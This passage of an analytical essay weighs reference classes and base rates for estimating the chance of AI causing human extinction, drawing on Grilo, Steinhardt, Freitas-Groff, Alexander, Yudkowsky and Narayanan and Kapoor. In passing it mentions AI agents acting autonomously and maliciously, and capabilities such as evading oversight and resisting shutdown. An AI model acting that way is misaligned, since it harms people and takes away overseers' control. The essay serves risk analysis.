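Grilo answers the objection that AI is unprecedented by arguing that the record already includes new technology, since weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds a slight downward trend over that period in the share of humanity that dies in conflict each year, with the fitted line falling about fivefold.

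The downward trend is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, because it depends on Grilo's correction for missing records, which raises the figure for 1400 by a factor of 25 and leaves the figure for 2000 unchanged. Without the correction, the fitted line would rise by a factor of six or seven. Better record-keeping probably explains some of that rise, but nobody knows how much, and Grilo was unsure whether the trend would still be downward with a different correction.

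Nuclear weapons also fit his argument poorly, since they existed for only the last 55 years of his data and no two countries have fought a nuclear war. *How bad could a war get?* argues that humanity's capacity for war was probably too small to threaten extinction in the past but no longer is. One team of scientists cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. This is over 60% of humanity, several times the share that the Black Death killed. Another team expects such a war to produce much less soot and therefore have less severe effects.

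Besides using the historical data, Grilo examined the details of nuclear war itself and estimated its yearly extinction risk at 5.53 × 10^-10, about 9,000 times lower than the figure he attributes to Ord. That estimate may be right, but it depends on how nuclear war would affect the climate and food supplies. Someone assessing AI would likewise have to consider how AI could kill people, and could not learn that from the history of cannons and rifles.

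### A new technology with old features

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt considers the objection that technology has made the present too different from the past for base rates to mean anything. He replies that base rates help identify which differences matter. People have invented many technologies, and by his count none has directly caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Being a new technology therefore can't by itself raise the risk far above the base rate.

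Steinhardt's count depends on how we assign blame, because technologies have contributed to catastrophes even when they were not the direct cause. The Second World War, which is on his list, could not have killed as many people without modern industry. Eight of the 17 events are famines, most of which struck people who depended on farming. Riris and colleagues found that farming and herding societies had significantly more frequent downturns than people who lived by marine foraging or small-scale food production, although farmers and herders were also more resilient. Steinhardt is still right that newness alone is not enough reason to expect a catastrophe, since most inventions have not contributed to one.

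He therefore looks for features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe, and finds that it could spread by copying itself, as pathogens do, and by coordinating, as armies do. He thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150. People have also had no time to adapt to AI, like the victims of an invasive species. He adds that AI might cause political unrest by putting people out of work, and could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies. It might also help to prevent famines, limit climate change and make people richer, but he gives these benefits less weight because many technologies offer them, while almost none can copy themselves and coordinate.

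This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than critics sometimes want. If AI is dangerous because it resembles plagues and armies, then it partly belongs to the class of threats the record already covers, and those have always left most people alive. Critics have a stronger argument when they stress that AI could both plan and copy itself. No cause of mass death in the record could do both, since plagues cannot plan and armies need years to raise and train each new generation of soldiers. The record therefore contains no test of how well the limits on past disasters would work against a threat that could do both.

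Geist, Meyer and colleagues at RAND (2026) have since taken the comparison with biology further. *The Ecology of AI Risk* uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI. Unlike death tolls, such indicators might eventually help show whether AI systems are starting to spread like an invasive species.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes recent cases in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, acted autonomously and maliciously. It also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems it covered incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown. The recent incidents make it harder to treat AI as just another weapon, since a weapon such as a cannon does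 not pursue plans its owner has not chosen, but they are not evidence that an AI could reach isolated survivors.

### Counting past inventions

Sceptics can also use inventions as the reference class. People have feared several technologies, and none has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff uses this record to estimate the probability of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention.

He starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard choice for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. In general, a Beta(a, b) prior works as if a person had already seen a extinctions and b safe inventions, so the starting estimate is a/(a + b). After n more inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is a/(a + b + n). With both parameters at 0.5, this becomes

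0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

The answer depends on how many past inventions counted as threatening. Freitas-Groff picked out the inventions on a timeline for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. His results imply about 81 inventions, or nine if related ones are grouped together. He also estimated the number from the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk, which gives about seven. The table includes two other priors for comparison and shows the chance that all the inventions would have been safe if each had carried a 10% risk.

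| Threatening inventions | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) | Chance of no extinction at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% | 0.13% | 48% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% | 39% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% | 0.02% |

If only seven or nine inventions were truly threatening, their safe record is compatible with a 10% risk from each. If all 81 were, the record is strong evidence against an average risk that high. But many of the 81 were probably never capable of killing everyone, and counting them lowers the estimated risk from AI even though they have little in common with it. Some of the others are still dangerous. Nuclear weapons passed the fifty-year mark in 1995, so a count of safe inventions includes them even though a nuclear war could still happen.

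The result depends as much on the prior as on the number of inventions counted. Beta(0.5, 0.5) assumes a 50% chance of extinction before any invention is tried, so Freitas-Groff thinks its results are too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. Starting at 1%, with Beta(0.01, 0.99), gives about one in 800 after seven safe inventions.

Critics insist that AI is unlike anything before it. If only machines more capable than people in general count as precedents, n is zero and the formula's estimate is just the prior that was assumed, which is 50% for Freitas-Groff's prior and 1% for the more sceptical one.

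## Which comparison should set the starting probability?

A driver belongs to several groups, such as people in the same city, people of the same age and owners of the same car. Each group has its own accident rate, so an insurer's starting estimate depends on which group it picks. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Insurers can manage this problem because the rates are fairly close and they have data on enough past drivers to check which grouping predicts best.

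AI is an invention, a commercial product, a possible weapon and perhaps a newcomer more capable than people, and the starting probability depends on which of these is used for comparison. The death tolls of plagues, famines and wars suggest a chance of extinction of around 0.1% per century, but about a third of large mammal species died out as humans spread, which suggests a much higher chance. Insurers estimating a driver's risk can narrow the comparison to, for example, 40-year-olds in one city with one type of car, and still have cases to count. Narrowing the comparison for AI soon leaves no cases, since nobody has yet lived alongside machines more capable than people in general.

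### Inventions or successors?

Different comparisons can give very different base rates. In a public argument in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI with fire and the printing press, whose long-term effects nobody foresaw. His essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thought that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together. Cowen wanted AI development to go ahead, though he supported safety work and had funded some.

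The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was, so he considered several versions. One was that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep the probability very low. He answered it with two different base rates. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by his count, a human or near-human species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times and then been wiped out by it, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

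Allowing for the small number of cases barely narrows the gap. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the estimate after k occurrences in n cases is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successor species. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. Weighting successor species at 35% and inventions at 65% gives about the same number, though he didn't say he averaged the two classes.

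Both of Alexander's counts are generous, since most of the inventions could never have killed everyone, and some early humans probably evolved into their successors or died out before meeting them. Dropping the doubtful cases makes the second base rate less certain but not small. If only four cases count, and rivals caused two of the extinctions, the same formula gives 3/6, or 50%.

Another version of Cowen's argument counts possible futures. If extinction is one of a hundred, its probability is 1%. Alexander pointed out that anyone can shrink this figure by thinking of more futures. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, or uranium buyers, and each added possibility would seem to make the starship safer.

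His own rule for total uncertainty, which gives 50% to any statement he knows nothing about, has a similar weakness. Extinction gets 50% if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but 33% if survival is split into survival under human control and survival under AI control, and all three outcomes are treated equally. Ignorance doesn't supply a probability, high or low, until somebody decides how to divide the possibilities. Cowen's remark about pessimism is more useful because it gives a reason to distrust long arguments for doom, though it doesn't provide an alternative probability.

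### Reasoning from mechanisms

People who write about AI risk call this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". The name appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he argues that the best response is usually not to play. A commenter called taw had dismissed the idea of rapidly self-improving AI, arguing that it belonged with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson had instead compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. From those he predicted that the next doubling time would be one or two weeks.

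Yudkowsky could have chosen a third reference class, containing the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest a much bigger break with the past. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that their class had been the right one.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are an excellent guide when they are similar enough. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline. Their record would have given them a better prediction than their plans did. Yudkowsky compared using past cases in this way to drawing another ball from the same barrel, and said it works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

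By that standard, neither the record of mass death nor the record of species extinctions is a proper reference class for AI. Mass deaths are a loose class, since a famine is very different from a war, but an AI that could plan and copy itself would differ from every member. The large mammals that people hunted resembled one another more than any of them resembled a technological society facing its own machines. Both records are better described as analogies, which can be informative but don't deserve the trust people give to, say, a student's record with deadlines.

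Yudkowsky preferred to ask how a self-improving AI would work and to make "weak, vague predictions" from the answer. He objected most to treating the outside view as a reason to stop listening to such arguments.

In the comments, Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought that outside and inside views differ only in degree, since both describe the world with abstractions, and that the important question is how well grounded those abstractions are. Yudkowsky's were "intelligence" and "self-improving". Hanson wanted to know what they left out and how well other people had predicted things with them.

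Hanson's reply is a good one, because earlier arguments from mechanisms are a reference class too, and many of them were wrong. We also can't use weak, vague predictions to determine whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. Someone who concludes from mechanisms that an AI would probably have a reason to kill people must still decide how far to trust that conclusion, and past arguments of this kind can help somewhat. But neither Hanson's reply nor the failures of other theorists can show that a particular causal argument is mistaken, because a sceptic would have to find the step that fails.

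### Should anyone give a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments should not act on any of these figures. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's track record. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

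They accept that no reference class is perfect and that the difference is one of degree. For car accidents, they say, changing the dataset might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. But animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents contain no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters disagree about.

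Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and they can estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to large ones, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

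That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the published graph. We can't use track records to settle who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If they forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score on a standard scoring rule. If both answered the same questions, we would need about a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone makes.

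Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and then spend their time with others who agree. They also think the logarithmic scoring rule gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the top of the range, because the penalty for saying 0% about something that happens is infinite. This last argument is weaker than the others, because the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the risks they consider possible, weighted by likelihood. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That average is near the top of the range because the higher possibility contributes almost all of the risk.

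One response is that governments need probabilities even when they are rough. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenario planning. Alexander defends such numbers more broadly in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using examples such as the chance that people land on Mars before 2050. Neither argument solves the problem that nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

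A better response is that many decisions don't need a precise estimate. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop a technology that humanity might not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that 1% is also an estimate, and that governments must justify restrictions, such as a ban on releasing models openly, to the people they burden. But doing nothing relies on an estimate too. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, a minister who rejects it on those grounds is acting as if the risk were no higher than that.

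If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% lacks support, and so does the claim that the Black Death makes that figure absurd.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff instead uses as many reference classes as he can find. Depending on how he interprets and combines them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. He calls these starting points, which people should adjust for other evidence. The table shows his figures for the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears.

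| Comparison | What he counts | Highest figure | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Extinctions of other species | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions so far (none), with an assumed prior | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Current AI systems | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
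| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and others | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The row for current AI systems contains an error, because its geometric mean is higher than the highest figure that goes into it, which is impossible. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough and says the extrapolation in that row fits the data poorly.

The comparisons also measure different things. Faulty brakes are a serious defect in a car, but they don't cause extinction, so the third row is informative only if an AI that malfunctions badly would kill everyone. Known threats such as asteroids don't plan, which is a reason to think the probability in the last row is too low for AI.

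Freitas-Groff has a reasonable answer to the charge of playing reference class tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, and seeing them together shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given estimate. An estimate far above 10% must rely on the effect of humans on other animals or on a very broad idea of a product defect. Few of the classes support a probability of doom above 50%, but several support one too high to dismiss as a remote possibility that matters only because the stakes are so large. His full range for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would come to control is 5% to 60%.

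He also answers Yudkowsky, saying that a reference class should be only the start of the discussion. To support starting there, he cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate. He also cites Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. But most of that evidence comes from projects and political events with many close precedents.

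The main difficulty is that the average depends on how someone divides the list into classes. The simple average of the five arithmetic means in the table is 2.6%. Asteroids, exploding stars, gamma-ray bursts and bioweapons now form one class, with a mean of 0.00539%. If someone split them into four classes, each with that mean, the average would fall to 1.6% without any new evidence about AI. Weights can correct for this, and Freitas-Groff uses them, but he chose them by intuition. His range is therefore useful for showing what different comparisons imply, but the means can be no more reliable than the weights.

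### What the weights do

Two classes are enough to show how much the weights matter. Suppose one gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, as a middling extrapolation from death tolls does, and the other gives 20%, a cautious figure for what happens to a species when a more capable one arrives. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on the first and 10% on the second gets

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%

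| Weight on the 20% class | Overall probability | Share that comes from the 20% class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 99% |
| 50% | 10.1% | Over 99% |

The second class supplies two-thirds of the total even at a weight of 1%. At a weight of 10%, lowering its base rate from 20% to 2% would cut the total from 2.09% to 0.29%. If the base rate stays at 20%, a sceptic who wants a total below 0.2% has to keep the weight on that class under about 0.5%, and a critic who wants to reach 10% without further evidence has to raise it to about 50%.

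This arithmetic is open to abuse, since anyone could invent a class that gives 100%, give it a modest 10% of the weight, and call the result a 10% risk. Grilo, discussing nuclear war, argued that the weight a model deserves depends partly on what it predicts, and that a high risk of extinction goes against the history of conflict. He is right about predictions that we can check against history. For example, six centuries of survival all but rule out a constant yearly extinction risk of 5%. But we have no history with superhuman AI to check predictions against. Reducing the weight on the second class because 20% looks too high beside the death tolls assumes that death tolls are the right comparison, which is the point in dispute. The weight should depend on how closely AI resembles the members of each class, and reasonable people can differ on that by a factor of ten or more.

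### How much evidence would it take?

Grilo, who asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone moves far from the casualty data, adds in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* that giving too little weight to the outside view is a major reason why people's estimates are too high. The strength of evidence that he demands is simplest to calculate in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI will kill everyone ÷ probability of the evidence if it won't)

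Raising the probability of AI extinction from 0.1% to 10% changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, so the evidence must be 111 times as likely if extinction will happen as if it won't. A starting probability of 10^-13, close to Grilo's 2023 estimate of the yearly risk from war, is odds of 1:10 trillion. Raising that to 1%, or 1:99, requires the evidence to favor extinction by a factor of about 100 billion.

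| Starting probability | Factor needed to reach 1% | Factor needed to reach 10% | Independent clues needed to reach 10%, if each is twice as likely when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 111 | About 7 |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 111,000 | About 17 |
| 10^-13 | 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^12 | About 40 |

Seven independent clues would be a lot, but AI research could conceivably supply them. It couldn't supply forty, especially since arguments about AI tend to share assumptions and so are far from independent. Anyone who accepts the smallest starting probability has therefore more or less decided the question before looking at the evidence about AI.

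Clare, whose estimate for war Grilo had set out to correct, objected to the 2023 figure for this reason. He pointed to the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, the tension over Taiwan, and military interest in biotechnology and AI, and said that the world didn't look that safe. He suspected that something is wrong with a method that needs almost unlimited evidence to reach a reasonable estimate, and he thought Grilo had overcorrected. Clare also doubted that old and new wars come from the same distribution. The Second World War was fought across several continents, which would have been impossible before the twentieth century.

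Grilo replied that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, and that alarming news would have seemed just as alarming in earlier centuries. By his figures, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since 1962. He added that the 2023 figure was not his best guess and not necessarily a starting point for formal updating, though he saw some merit in using it that way. This caveat makes the figure less objectionable but also less useful. His later demand for extraordinary evidence makes sense only if the casualty data do set the starting point.

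A researcher who writes as Linch asked Grilo how historical data could support a yearly risk far below one in a billion. Only about four billion species have ever existed, so Linch thought that even if none of them had died out through conflict, the count alone couldn't justify a prior much lower than one in four billion. Grilo answered that the same reasoning would give a person born in 2024 an appreciable chance of growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The spread of human heights shows that this chance is negligible.

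Linch replied that we are confident about height because of physics and biology, not because of a curve. Bones and muscles couldn't support such a body, and it would run out of food and air. The curve on its own is much less reliable. Men average about 172 cm, with a standard deviation of about 8 cm, so 242 cm is almost nine standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve puts the chance of that at about one in a billion billion, but another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have grown taller than 242 cm. Some people reach such heights because of a medical condition, which could not have been inferred from the variation among everyone else.

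Grilo answered, fairly, that he fits his curves only to the most extreme data. The 33rd tallest person on record was 242 cm tall, so his method wouldn't have ruled out that height. But this supports the method only for sizes close to those already seen. Extinction would be at least a hundred times as deadly as the worst year in his war data, and unlike a person tall enough to reach the Sun, it is physically possible.

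Linch argued that a few dozen data points can't exclude a small chance that the curve has the wrong shape, and that even a small chance can greatly raise the estimated risk. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that past wars are the wrong comparison for a war involving advanced AI, and that the yearly risk of extinction would then be 0.1%. The overall risk would be at least one in a million a year, ten million times the 10^-13 that the curve gives. A forecaster would have to be almost perfectly certain that the wars of the past six centuries are the right comparison to use 10^-13 as the starting probability for an AI conflict.
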